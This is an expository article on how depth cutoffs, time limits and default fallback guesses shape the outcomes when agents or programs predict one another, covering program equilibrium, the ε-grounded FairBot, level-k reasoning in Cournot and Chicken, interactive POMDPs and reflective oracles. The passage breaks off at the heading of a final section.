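# How time limits and default guesses distort decisions when agents predict agents like themselves

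## Cutoffs, fallbacks and agents that predict each other

Most planners, whether people or programs, have to act before they have worked everything out. Stopping early usually just makes their plan somewhat worse. The effect is harder to determine when two planners are each trying to predict the other. Decision theorists, game theorists and computer scientists have studied such cases, often with very small programs, because anyone can inspect a program's reasoning line by line.

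Suppose two copies of a program meet, and each can choose A or B. The program's rule is to simulate the other program and make the same choice. The first copy simulates the second, but the simulated copy follows the same rule, so it simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation waits for the result of the one inside it, and because there is no innermost simulation, none of them ever finishes. A faster computer would only start new simulations more quickly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes this as an infinite regress.

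The regress occurs only if each program simulates the other. If the second program chose A without simulating the first, the first one's simulation would end at once. Detecting the loop doesn't help much, because both copies choosing A and both choosing B would satisfy the rule, which gives no reason to prefer either. So something outside the rule has to end the computation and supply a default answer. If the programmer stops the simulation at the thousandth level and makes that level return A, each level above copies the answer from the one below, and both real programs choose A. If that level returned B instead, both would choose B, because the other levels only pass the default along and don't affect the choice.

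### Cutoffs and fallbacks

A cutoff is the rule that ends a computation before it is complete. It comes in five kinds.

| Cutoff | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Running time | A trading program must place its order within one second. |
| Search depth | Moves ahead | A chess program examines every line six moves deep and goes no further. |
| Nesting depth | Layers of "I predict that you predict that I..." | A bidder works out what a rival expects it to bid, and stops there. |
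| Proof length | Characters in a proof | A program checks every proof of up to a million characters, then gives up. |
| Random stop | Nothing fixed in advance | Before each new simulation, a program stops with probability 1 in 100. |

The fallback is whatever the planner uses when it reaches the cutoff. A fallback action replaces the whole decision. For example, a program may defect if it has found no proof by the cutoff. A fallback prediction replaces only the forecast of another agent, such as "my rival bids at random", and the planner still works out its own best reply. A fallback value is a number used as the value of a position the search never explored. A chess program, for instance, may count the pieces left on the board and use the total in place of the result of playing the game out. Fallback values are probably the hardest to spot from outside, because the planner compares them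 with values it computed properly and the action it chooses looks like a considered choice.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A guess about an agent that shares the guesser's reasoning, or reads it, can cause or prevent the behaviour it predicts. By contrast, a hiker who has no time to study the forecast and guesses "dry" may get soaked, but the guess doesn't affect the rain. Settings where a guess can affect the behaviour it predicts are self-referential, meaning that the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's own reasoning, or on another agent that reasons about the first.

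Let p be the planner's prediction, and let f(p) be what happens once everyone acts on p. For the weather, f(p) is the same for every p. For the two copying programs, f(A) = A and f(B) = B, so either guess comes true. Suppose instead that two identical route planners choose between a north road and a south road, and each sends its driver down the one it expects the other driver to avoid. If both run out of time and fall back on the guess that the other driver will go north, both send their drivers south. Here f(north) = south and f(south) = north, so the guess is wrong whichever road it names.

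A fixed point is a prediction that remains true once everyone acts on it, or a p for which f(p) = p. The weather example has one fixed point, the copying programs have two, and the route planners have none if the prediction must name a single road. Predicting even odds would be a fixed point if both planners then tossed a coin. More simulation will not settle which of two fixed points to predict or find one that does not exist, so in those cases the fallback determines the result.

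In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) formalized this idea for programs whose choices depend on one another's. They call an outcome coherent when the conditions in each player's program justify every decision that player makes. Checking whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in all cases. Barasz and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty, which is that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so searching for fixed points does not by itself tell a program what to do.

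Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, draw on theorems about programs to suggest that something similar could happen between human institutions. They imagine two institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other, but each would defect if it could confidently predict that the other will. If the two let each other see their inner workings, they could set off a self-fulfilling prophecy of defection.

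### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects, so defecting always gives exactly 1 more. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0, when each could have had 2. If A means cooperate and B means defect, the two copying programs get 2 each or 0 each, depending on what the programmer wrote at the thousandth level.

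A choice is biased when it leans towards the fallback, exploitable when another agent can gain by triggering or anticipating the fallback, and unstable when a small change in the cutoff or the fallback reverses it. A small program from Critch and colleagues has all three faults. It reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof of at most ten characters that the opponent will defect. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise, it cooperates. Hardly any proof fits into ten characters, so the program cooperates with almost every opponent. Against an opponent that always defects, it gets −1 and the opponent gets 3. If the limit is raised to a billion characters, the program finds the proof and defects, and both get 0. Somewhere between those limits, allowing one more character turns cooperation into defection.

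These faults can occur separately. The two copying programs would have made the same choice if the simulation had stopped at level 1,001, so the exact depth does not matter to them, but changing the fallback reverses their choices. A bias may also do no harm, as when two copies lean towards cooperating with each other and do very well as a result.

### Newcomb's problem

The other standard problem has one player and a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor, which has a good record, has already studied the player. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

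One argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, so the two together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking only the opaque box is based on how much players who make each choice win on average. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box yields q × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000. Taking one box yields more on average if q exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

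The main question is whether the player should treat the prediction as fixed even though it came from examining how the player decides. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did, and recommends taking one. Barasz and colleagues regard the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. In both, the other side's move depends on how one would decide. The predictor may also face a cutoff. If it runs out of time while simulating the player, it still has to fill the box or leave it empty.

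### Program games and the exact-copy program

A program game formalizes this mutual reading. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, or a probability for each action, and the players receive the payoffs of the original game. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, where no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

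His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and can get at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players are selfish and play only once. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

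The exact-copy program escapes the regress because it only compares two finite texts, which always ends, and never predicts anything. Tennenholtz also kept loops out of his programming language, so every program halts. Looser set-ups need a rule for programs that run for ever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows for counting them as having played some default, such as defection. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the host, Filan, recalls a tournament with a harsher rule, which disqualified any program that ran for too long. In both cases the rules of the game set the fallback, and the players cannot choose it.

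Matching texts can support much more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any payoffs the players could reach with some strategies, including randomised ones, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time. The first player then averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8, and the second 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first player has no reason to back out, since any other program would trigger punishment and earn it at most 0. The deal can hold as long as the second player cooperates at least a third of the time, the rate at which the first player's average falls to 0.

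All of this depends on both players submitting the same characters in the same order. Van der Hoek and colleagues credit J. V. Howard, who studied self-recognising programs in 1988, with observing that adding a few spaces produces a different "type" of player. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The instructions mean the same thing, but because the texts differ, both players get 0 instead of 2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "extremely fragile", and Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, thought this equilibrium unlikely to arise in practice. That seems right for programs that strangers write independently, but it is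 less convincing where the players can agree on a text beforehand or where both sides run copies of the same software.

The exact-copy program has the advantage of being unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. (Their term is narrower than "exploitable" as defined above, which covers any gain from another agent's fallback.) In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) agrees but still calls the program "a poor citizen" because it defects on agents that behave identically but are written in a different format or language. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable program texts, but someone would have to draw it up in advance, and Barasz and colleagues still consider the resulting cooperation brittle.

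The obvious fix is to compare the programs' behaviour instead of their text. This can only be done with partial methods because, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Partial methods need a stopping point. Some designs search for a proof up to a fixed length, and others simulate the opponent and stop at random.

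## Stopping at a fixed depth of "I think that you think"

A planner can also stop after a number of layers of "I predict that you predict" chosen in advance, with a fallback prediction under the last one. Albrecht and Stone (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. Agent A predicts agent B by simulating B's decision, which needs B's prediction of A, and so on down to the chosen depth. A fixed probability distribution, such as equal odds for every action, then replaces the next prediction. Each layer computes the best reply to the prediction below it, and A acts on the final result.

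Albrecht and Stone point out that this procedure makes each agent assume that it reasons more deeply than the other. If A computes five layers, it models B as computing four. Two copies of the same planner therefore each misjudge the other's depth. The harm depends on how much a wrong prediction changes an agent's best reply.

### When the fallback washes out

Let x₀ be the fallback prediction and f(x) the best reply to a prediction x. If all the agents are in the same position, the same f applies at every layer, so x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on. A planner with nesting depth n plays xₙ and expects the other agent to play xₙ₋₁. The two actions are equal only at a fixed point x*, where f(x*) = x*.

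Suppose that f is a straight line with slope s, so that f(x) = a + sx. Since x* = a + sx*, subtracting one equation from the other gives f(x) − x* = s(x − x*). Each layer multiplies the distance from the fixed point by s, and after n layers:

xₙ − x* = sⁿ(x₀ − x*)

If s lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks with every layer, and the fallback matters less and less. If s is exactly −1, the distance never changes. If the absolute value of s is greater than 1, each layer amplifies the error in the fallback. When s is negative, successive layers land on opposite sides of the fixed point. If f is curved, the formula holds approximately near the fixed point, with s as the slope there. If the absolute value of the slope never exceeds some number c below 1, n layers reduce any starting error to at most cⁿ times its original size.

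Two cases from the previous section fit this pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to any move, so the slope is 0 and a single layer removes the fallback's effect. For the copying programs, f(x) = x, so the slope is 1 and every prediction is a fixed point. The fallback therefore passes unchanged through any number of layers, which is why the answer at the thousandth level determined the outcome.

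### Cournot competition

In Cournot competition, several firms choose at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, or zero if output exceeds 12, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q and expects the others to produce Q in total expects to earn q(12 − q − Q), which is highest at q = 6 − Q/2. If it expects the others to produce 12 or more, it produces nothing.

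With two firms, f(x) = 6 − x/2 and the slope is −1/2. A fallback of 0 means that a firm guesses its rival will produce nothing, and the layers then give 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, approaching the fixed point at 4. Each additional firm adds another −1/2 to the slope, because every firm replies to the combined output of the others. With three firms, the slope is −1 and the fixed point is 3, and with four, they are −3/2 and 2.4.

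| Layers | Two firms, fallback 0 | Three firms, fallback 2.5 | Four firms, fallback 2.5 | Four firms, fallback 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.06 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 2.91 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.13 | 3.5 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 |

The four-firm columns show that a good guess helps little when the slope is steep. A fallback of 2.5 is only 0.1 away from the fixed point, yet by the ninth layer the firms alternate between 0 and 6, just as they do with a fallback of 0. If all four stop at an odd depth with a fallback of 0, they produce a total of 24 units, the price is zero and nobody earns anything. If they all stop at an even depth, they produce nothing. At the fixed point each would earn 5.76.

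These firms can also be exploited. A firm that knows the other three will stop at an even depth can produce 6, have the market to itself and earn 36.

Even when the fallback's influence fades with depth, adding layers doesn't always raise profits. Two firms that stop at depth 2 produce 3 each and earn 18 each, because together they happen to produce what a cartel would. At depth 3 they earn 13.5 each, and at the fixed point they earn 16. More layers make the firms' predictions more accurate, but accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to the highest profit for both firms.

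### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The row driver's payoff comes first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The best reply is always the opposite of what the other driver does, so each added layer flips the choice. With the fallback "the other driver swerves", a driver at depth 1 goes straight, one at depth 2 swerves and one at depth 3 goes straight. If two copies meet at depth 3, each models the other as a depth-2 driver, predicts a swerve and goes straight, so they crash. Two copies at depth 4 both swerve because each expects the other to go straight. Copies at the same depth mispredict each other at every depth, but they crash only when the depth is odd.

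When a depth-4 driver meets a depth-3 driver, the depth-4 driver correctly predicts that the other will go straight, so it swerves and gets −1, while the depth-3 driver gets 1. A driver known to stop at an odd depth can therefore get anyone who knows this to swerve.

The outcome depends on the fallback as much as on the depth. Suppose a driver expects the other to go straight with probability p. Going straight then yields (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p on average, and swerving yields −p. The two are equal at p = 1/10, so a driver whose fallback is 9% goes straight, as if certain that the other will swerve, and one whose fallback is 11% swerves. The most common fallback, equal odds, is well above this threshold, so a depth-1 driver swerves, and two drivers who stop at the same depth now crash when that depth is even.

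The reasoning has a fixed point at 1/10, where each driver goes straight one time in ten. Adding layers of reasoning never reaches it from any other starting point, because the best reply jumps from one action to the other there. Extra computing time does not help, although drawing the depth at random can keep two copies from always making the same mistake.

### What planning methods put at the bottom

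Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and colleagues developed the Recursive Modeling Method from 1991 onwards. Albrecht and Stone explain that it lets an agent account for uncertainty about the other agent's payoffs and depth of reasoning. The agent predicts the other's action under each possible model and weights each prediction by how likely it thinks that model is. The recursion can end with a "no-information" model, which treats every action as equally likely.

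Uncertainty about the other driver's depth can prevent the crash in Chicken. A driver that thinks the other is equally likely to stop at depth 2 or depth 3 expects it to go straight half the time, so it swerves. If both drivers reason this way, both swerve. Their predictions are still wrong, but the error now leads to caution instead of a crash. In a game where caution does more harm than boldness, the same uncertainty could make the outcome worse.

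*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) sets out the method's successor, the interactive POMDP, in full. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of how an agent plans when it cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. In the interactive version, the agent also assigns probabilities to possible models of the other planner, and those models can include beliefs about the first agent. If this nesting is endless, a program can only approach the solution in the limit, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a version with finitely many levels. At level 0, the agent treats the other planner's actions as random noise in the environment.

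Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. A planner loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. Listening for growls uses up 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. In the two-player version, the tiger's position is redrawn at random whenever either player opens a door, so earlier growls no longer show where it is. A planner therefore needs to know how likely the other player is to have just opened a door.

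The noise probabilities at level 0 come from a one-step version of the game. In that version, opening a door beats listening only if the planner is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, since at 90% the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. If every belief the other planner might hold is equally likely, that planner opens the left door with probability 0.1, opens the right with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. The level-0 planner uses these probabilities at every step.

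A level-1 planner works out what the other agent has probably heard and how many steps it has left. In a three-step game, after one round of listening, it gives the other agent a probability of about 0.009 of opening the left door, 0.966 of listening and 0.025 of opening the right door. That is about a 3% chance that a door opens, compared with 20% under the level-0 planner's noise model. Because the level-0 planner overestimates this chance, it gives too little weight to growls that are still good evidence. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that the two planners do equally well in a one-step game, but that the level-1 planner can expect a higher reward in games of two and three steps.

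That calculation assumes the level-1 planner's model of its opponent is correct. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that a planner with finitely many levels may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Adding levels cannot make such a planner perfect, because it would have to model the other agent's model of the planner. They compare this obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

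Limited computation also keeps the number of levels small. If a planner considers M models at each of l levels, it has to solve on the order of Mˡ planning problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) reduces the work by sampling possible states and models, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the nesting level, and the paper's error bounds cover only a single level of nesting. In practice, the fallback therefore tends to sit one or two levels below the decision, too few for even a gentle slope to remove its influence.

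*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) presents the "nested MDP", a method that needs less computation but requires that both agents can observe the world fully. The computation grows only in proportion to the depth. At the bottom level, the other agent acts uniformly at random. Each higher level assumes that the other agent may be at any of the lower levels, with equal weights if nothing better is known.

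Even when the slope is steep, outputs can settle if each layer predicts a mix of the layers below it. In the four-firm Cournot game, if each layer replies to the average output of all the layers below it, starting from a fallback of 0, the outputs are 6, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.34. They approach 2.4, whereas the ordinary layers swing between 0 and 6. With every layer, the fallback makes up a smaller share of the average and the output changes by less.

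Hoang and Low also proved that the loss from planning on a wrong prediction is at most proportional to the error in that prediction, which limits the loss when the error is small. But when two copies play Chicken and each assumes the other reasons exactly one layer less deeply, the error is as large as it can be, and the bound doesn't rule out a crash.

| Method | What ends the recursion | What a higher layer assumes about the other agent |
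|---|---|---|
| Recursive Modeling Method | Often equal odds for every action | Several possible models, weighted by probability |
| Finitely nested interactive POMDP | Random noise in the environment, or a simple rule of behaviour | Any model at a lower level, with weights updated from observations |
| Nested MDP | Equal odds for every action | Any lower level, equally weighted by default |
| Level-k model | A player who does not reason about others, usually a random one | Exactly one level lower |
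| Cognitive hierarchy | The same kind of player | All lower levels, in the proportions found in the population |

"Level 0" means different things in different rows. In a level-k model, the level-0 player doesn't reason about anyone, and the level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0. Hoang and Low's level-0 agent already gives a best reply to random play, so a level-k theorist would call it level 1. In Chicken, this difference in labelling is enough to change the outcome from a swerve to a crash.

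The same ambiguity can spoil an experiment. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how well language models reply to opponents of a given depth. In one condition, the model is given 30 of the opponent's past moves, and a level-0 opponent moves at random. In the other, the model is given a description of the opponent, and a level-0 opponent plays one named action. Against a level-0 opponent, the model must detect that the moves have no pattern in the first condition, but only has to reply to a stated action in the second. The paper therefore warns against comparing level-0 accuracy across the two conditions.

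In games where the players have different options, the depth of reasoning determines whose fallback (level-0) strategy matters. *R2-B2* (2020), an algorithm for learning in repeated games, lets a player reason at any level k. If k is odd, the recursion ends with an assumption about the opponent's level-0 strategy, and if k is even, it ends with the opponent's reply to the player's own level-0 strategy. Adding a layer therefore replaces one assumption with another. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) lists the need to specify level-0 strategies in advance as a limitation of the whole approach.

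### Guessing games with people and language models

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models began as descriptions of how people play. A common test is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to half the average wins. If we ignore a player's own effect on the average, the best response to an average guess of x is f(x) = x/2, which has a slope of 1/2 and a single fixed point at 0.

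*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) works out the guess at each level. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks half of that, 25, and a level-2 player picks about 13. Six layers would bring the guess below 1. The paper cites experiments by Coricelli and Nagel in which most people chose between 13 and 25, which fits one or two layers of reasoning on top of a default guess of 50. Anyone who computed the fixed point and guessed 0 would usually lose to them.

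However, we can't infer a player's depth from a guess unless we know the fallback. Someone who starts from 50 and reasons for one layer picks 25, and so does someone who starts from 100 and reasons for two. So the estimate that people use one or two layers depends partly on the assumption that they start from random play.

In 2004, Camerer and colleagues fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to a large body of data on human play. In their model, the number of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution, and each player knows the relative numbers at the levels below. Albrecht and Stone report an average depth of 1.5, which puts about 22% of players at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player ignores everyone at its own level or above, so it expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to guess 25. It therefore expects an average of 35 and picks half of that, 17.5.

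In this model, the fallback affects guesses at every level of reasoning. A level-3 player picks about 14.8, and a player's guess stays above 13 however deeply it reasons, because it expects at least 22% of the people it meets to guess at random. Doubling the level-0 average would double every guess. If a fifth of the players really do guess at random, the player's expectation is correct and the fallback's continued influence does no harm. If level 0 is only a convenient assumption, the error carries into the guesses at every level.

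Experiments with language models also suggest that the benefit of deeper reasoning depends on the opponent's depth. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) had models play a version in which the target was 0.8 times the average. Against opponents prompted to answer directly, which the paper counts as level 1, a level-2 player won 82% of the time and a level-3 player 77%. Against level-2 opponents, moving from level 2 to level 3 raised the win rate from 52% to 60%. The drop from 82% to 77% is small, but a drop makes sense because if the opponents guess 40, the target is close to the level-2 guess of 32, and the level-3 guess of 25.6 is too low.

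Albrecht and Stone describe a similar result for purely artificial agents. De Weerd and colleagues had such agents play repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiate with each other, and found no significant benefit from reasoning more than two levels deep. In rock-paper-scissors, if the fallback is "rock", each added level of reasoning changes the move, first to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, so a player who reasons three levels deeper makes the same move.

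### Solving for a fixed point

Layered reasoning fails in Chicken because it never reaches the fixed point. The alternative is to start from a fixed point, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how agents could do this without simulating each other. The agents consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell in one step whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

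That last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. A definite yes would make it output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so both answers would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once.

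An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the outcomes of actions 0 and 1. The agent writes a small program that computes both utilities and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. On average, this probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether the program's overall chance of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Because the agent asks only one question and runs no simulation itself, it always finishes, even when every other agent in its world works the same way.

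Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads the agents to play it. Chicken has three equilibria: the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, the reverse, or each goes straight with probability 1/10. If the drivers run identical programs, they ask the oracle the same question and it answers both with the same probabilities, so only the third equilibrium is possible. They then crash one time in a hundred, whatever fallback the programmer might have chosen.

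Distinguishable drivers could end up in any of the three equilibria, depending on the oracle, and they have to share the same oracle. If one driver's oracle selects "the first goes straight" and the other's selects "the second goes straight", both may go straight and crash. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that is common knowledge among the players. The oracle thus chooses between fixed points, as a shared fallback did for the copying programs.

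### How much computing power an oracle needs

No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle for all questions. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's prediction of its own behavior and reliably do the opposite. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can produce estimates that converge on the oracle's answer, though nobody can tell in general how close the latest estimate is. A planner that had to act at a deadline would use its latest estimate as a fallback prediction, with an error of unknown size.

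A bounded version exists for a limited set of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of n questions about programs. Each program can consult the oracle at most B times, and only about questions in the set, including its own. They turn these questions into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. Any Nash equilibrium gives answers that meet the oracle's conditions. The contradictory program above needs one question and one consultation, so it becomes a game with three players.

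Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore be used to build a small reflective oracle with finite computation. But no fast general method is known, and if there are several equilibria, two planners using different methods may find different ones. For a handful of agents with a known set of questions, this seems a real alternative to stopping at a fixed depth, provided they agree on the method beforehand.

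### Agents that learn about each other

The agents so far know what game they are in and how the others decide, but a learning agent starts with a range of hypotheses about the others and updates them. If the range includes what the others actually do, it has what Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", and the agent's predictions improve until they are accurate. Finitely nested planners can lack a grain of truth, because a planner at level 2 has no hypothesis that describes an opponent at level 3. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. The addition changes the first agent's best strategy, which may now fall outside the second agent's hypotheses, and adding that strategy to them changes the second agent's best strategy in turn.

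Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for agents whose hypotheses cover the whole class. They proved that such agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in a known game that repeats forever. They proved a similar result in unknown games for agents that pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. These strategies are limit-computable, so the results describe the agents' eventual behavior and guarantee nothing for an agent that has to stop at a fixed time.

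The same loop appears when a single predictor is meant to be among its own hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The best predictor for a class of hypotheses normally needs more computing power than the hypotheses do. Giving both a stronger ordinary oracle recreates the gap one level up, much as adding a level to a nested planner does. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts, and so do hypotheses built from its forecasts.

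Reflective-oracle agents judge an action only by what it causes, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues developed an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. This agent can learn that similar agents tend to act as it does, so it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. Against a copy, it expects that if it cooperates, the copy will too, so it cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, each copy gets 2, while two reflective-oracle agents get 0 each.

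Meulemans and colleagues' main result is a proof that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions and the others' go together. The guarantee is limited because the equilibrium depends on the agents' own beliefs. Convergence to an equilibrium based on their true similarities requires further conditions.

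The Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that has been proved to exist, supplies the grain of truth. It can reason about universes that contain agents using the same inductor, and it offers an alternative to reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones. Universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the inductor favours the hypothesis that other agents resemble the one using it.

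No program can run this inductor exactly, because for any computable predictor there is a computable universe where the outcome it rates less likely always happens. Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as idealised and suggest them as a theoretical model for today's foundation-model agents, which also predict actions and observations together. A real system of that kind would have to consider fewer universes or stop its calculations early, and the convergence proof for the ideal agent doesn't show how well such a system would predict its copies.

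## Stopping a simulation at random

No real program can consult a reflective oracle, but in a program game it can run its opponent's code. A programmer could add a depth counter to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever. When the counter is at n, the program simulates its opponent playing against a copy of itself with the counter at n − 1, then copies the opponent's move in that simulation. When the counter is at 0, it cooperates without simulating anything. As with the copying programs, this fallback move determines the result, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other.

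### Why a visible counter fails

Suppose a rival knows that the counter will start at 10 and submits a program that reads the counter in its opponent's code, cooperates if it is 9 or less, and defects if it is 10. The counter program simulates the rival's program against a copy with the counter at 9, finds that it cooperates, and cooperates too. In the real game the rival's program reads 10 and defects, so the rival gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A larger starting number, such as a million, would not help if the rival knew it.

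Drawing the starting number at random helps because a rival who guesses it wrong gains nothing. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates always loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. If the rival's program defects whenever the counter reads k, it saves 1 point if the counter started at k. But it forfeits 3 points if the counter started at k + 1, because the counter program then simulates the rival against a version of itself whose counter reads k, and copies the defection.

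If every starting number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, defecting lowers a rival's expected score at every number except 1,000. The counter never starts at 1,001, so a rival can defect at 1,000 without risk and gain a point in one game out of a thousand. To prevent this, the programmer needs a distribution with no highest number. Suppose each starting number is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. Defecting at k then raises the rival's expected score only if 1 > 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε > 2/3.

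### The ε-grounded FairBot

The program that Oesterheld proposed in 2018 produces the same distribution of depths without a counter. It is the ε-grounded FairBot, and it has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and make the same move.

When two copies meet, the first cooperates at once with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the second, which likewise either cooperates at once with probability ε or simulates the first, and so on. The chain reaches at least n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average depth is the sum of these probabilities over all n ≥ 1, which is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.01, the average is 99 simulations, and about one chain in 23,000 reaches a thousand.

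The first simulation to stop returns "cooperate", and every copy above it repeats that move. The two real programs run separate chains, usually of different lengths, but both always cooperate. An opponent that reads the code sees the same text in a simulation as in the real game, so it has no number it can use to work out when defecting is safe.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, each layer above it to the next round, and the real game to the last. The chain of simulations is like a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, so the players never know which round is the last.

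Tit for tat and the ε-grounded program also lose the same amount to an opponent that always defects. Tit for tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing after that. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the loss comes to ε per round. The ε-grounded program also loses ε on average in its single game. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move can be turned into an ε-grounded program that is exactly as exploitable as the strategy. This design doesn't work for strategies that need a longer memory, such as the grim trigger, which defects for ever after a single defection.

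### Why cooperating pays

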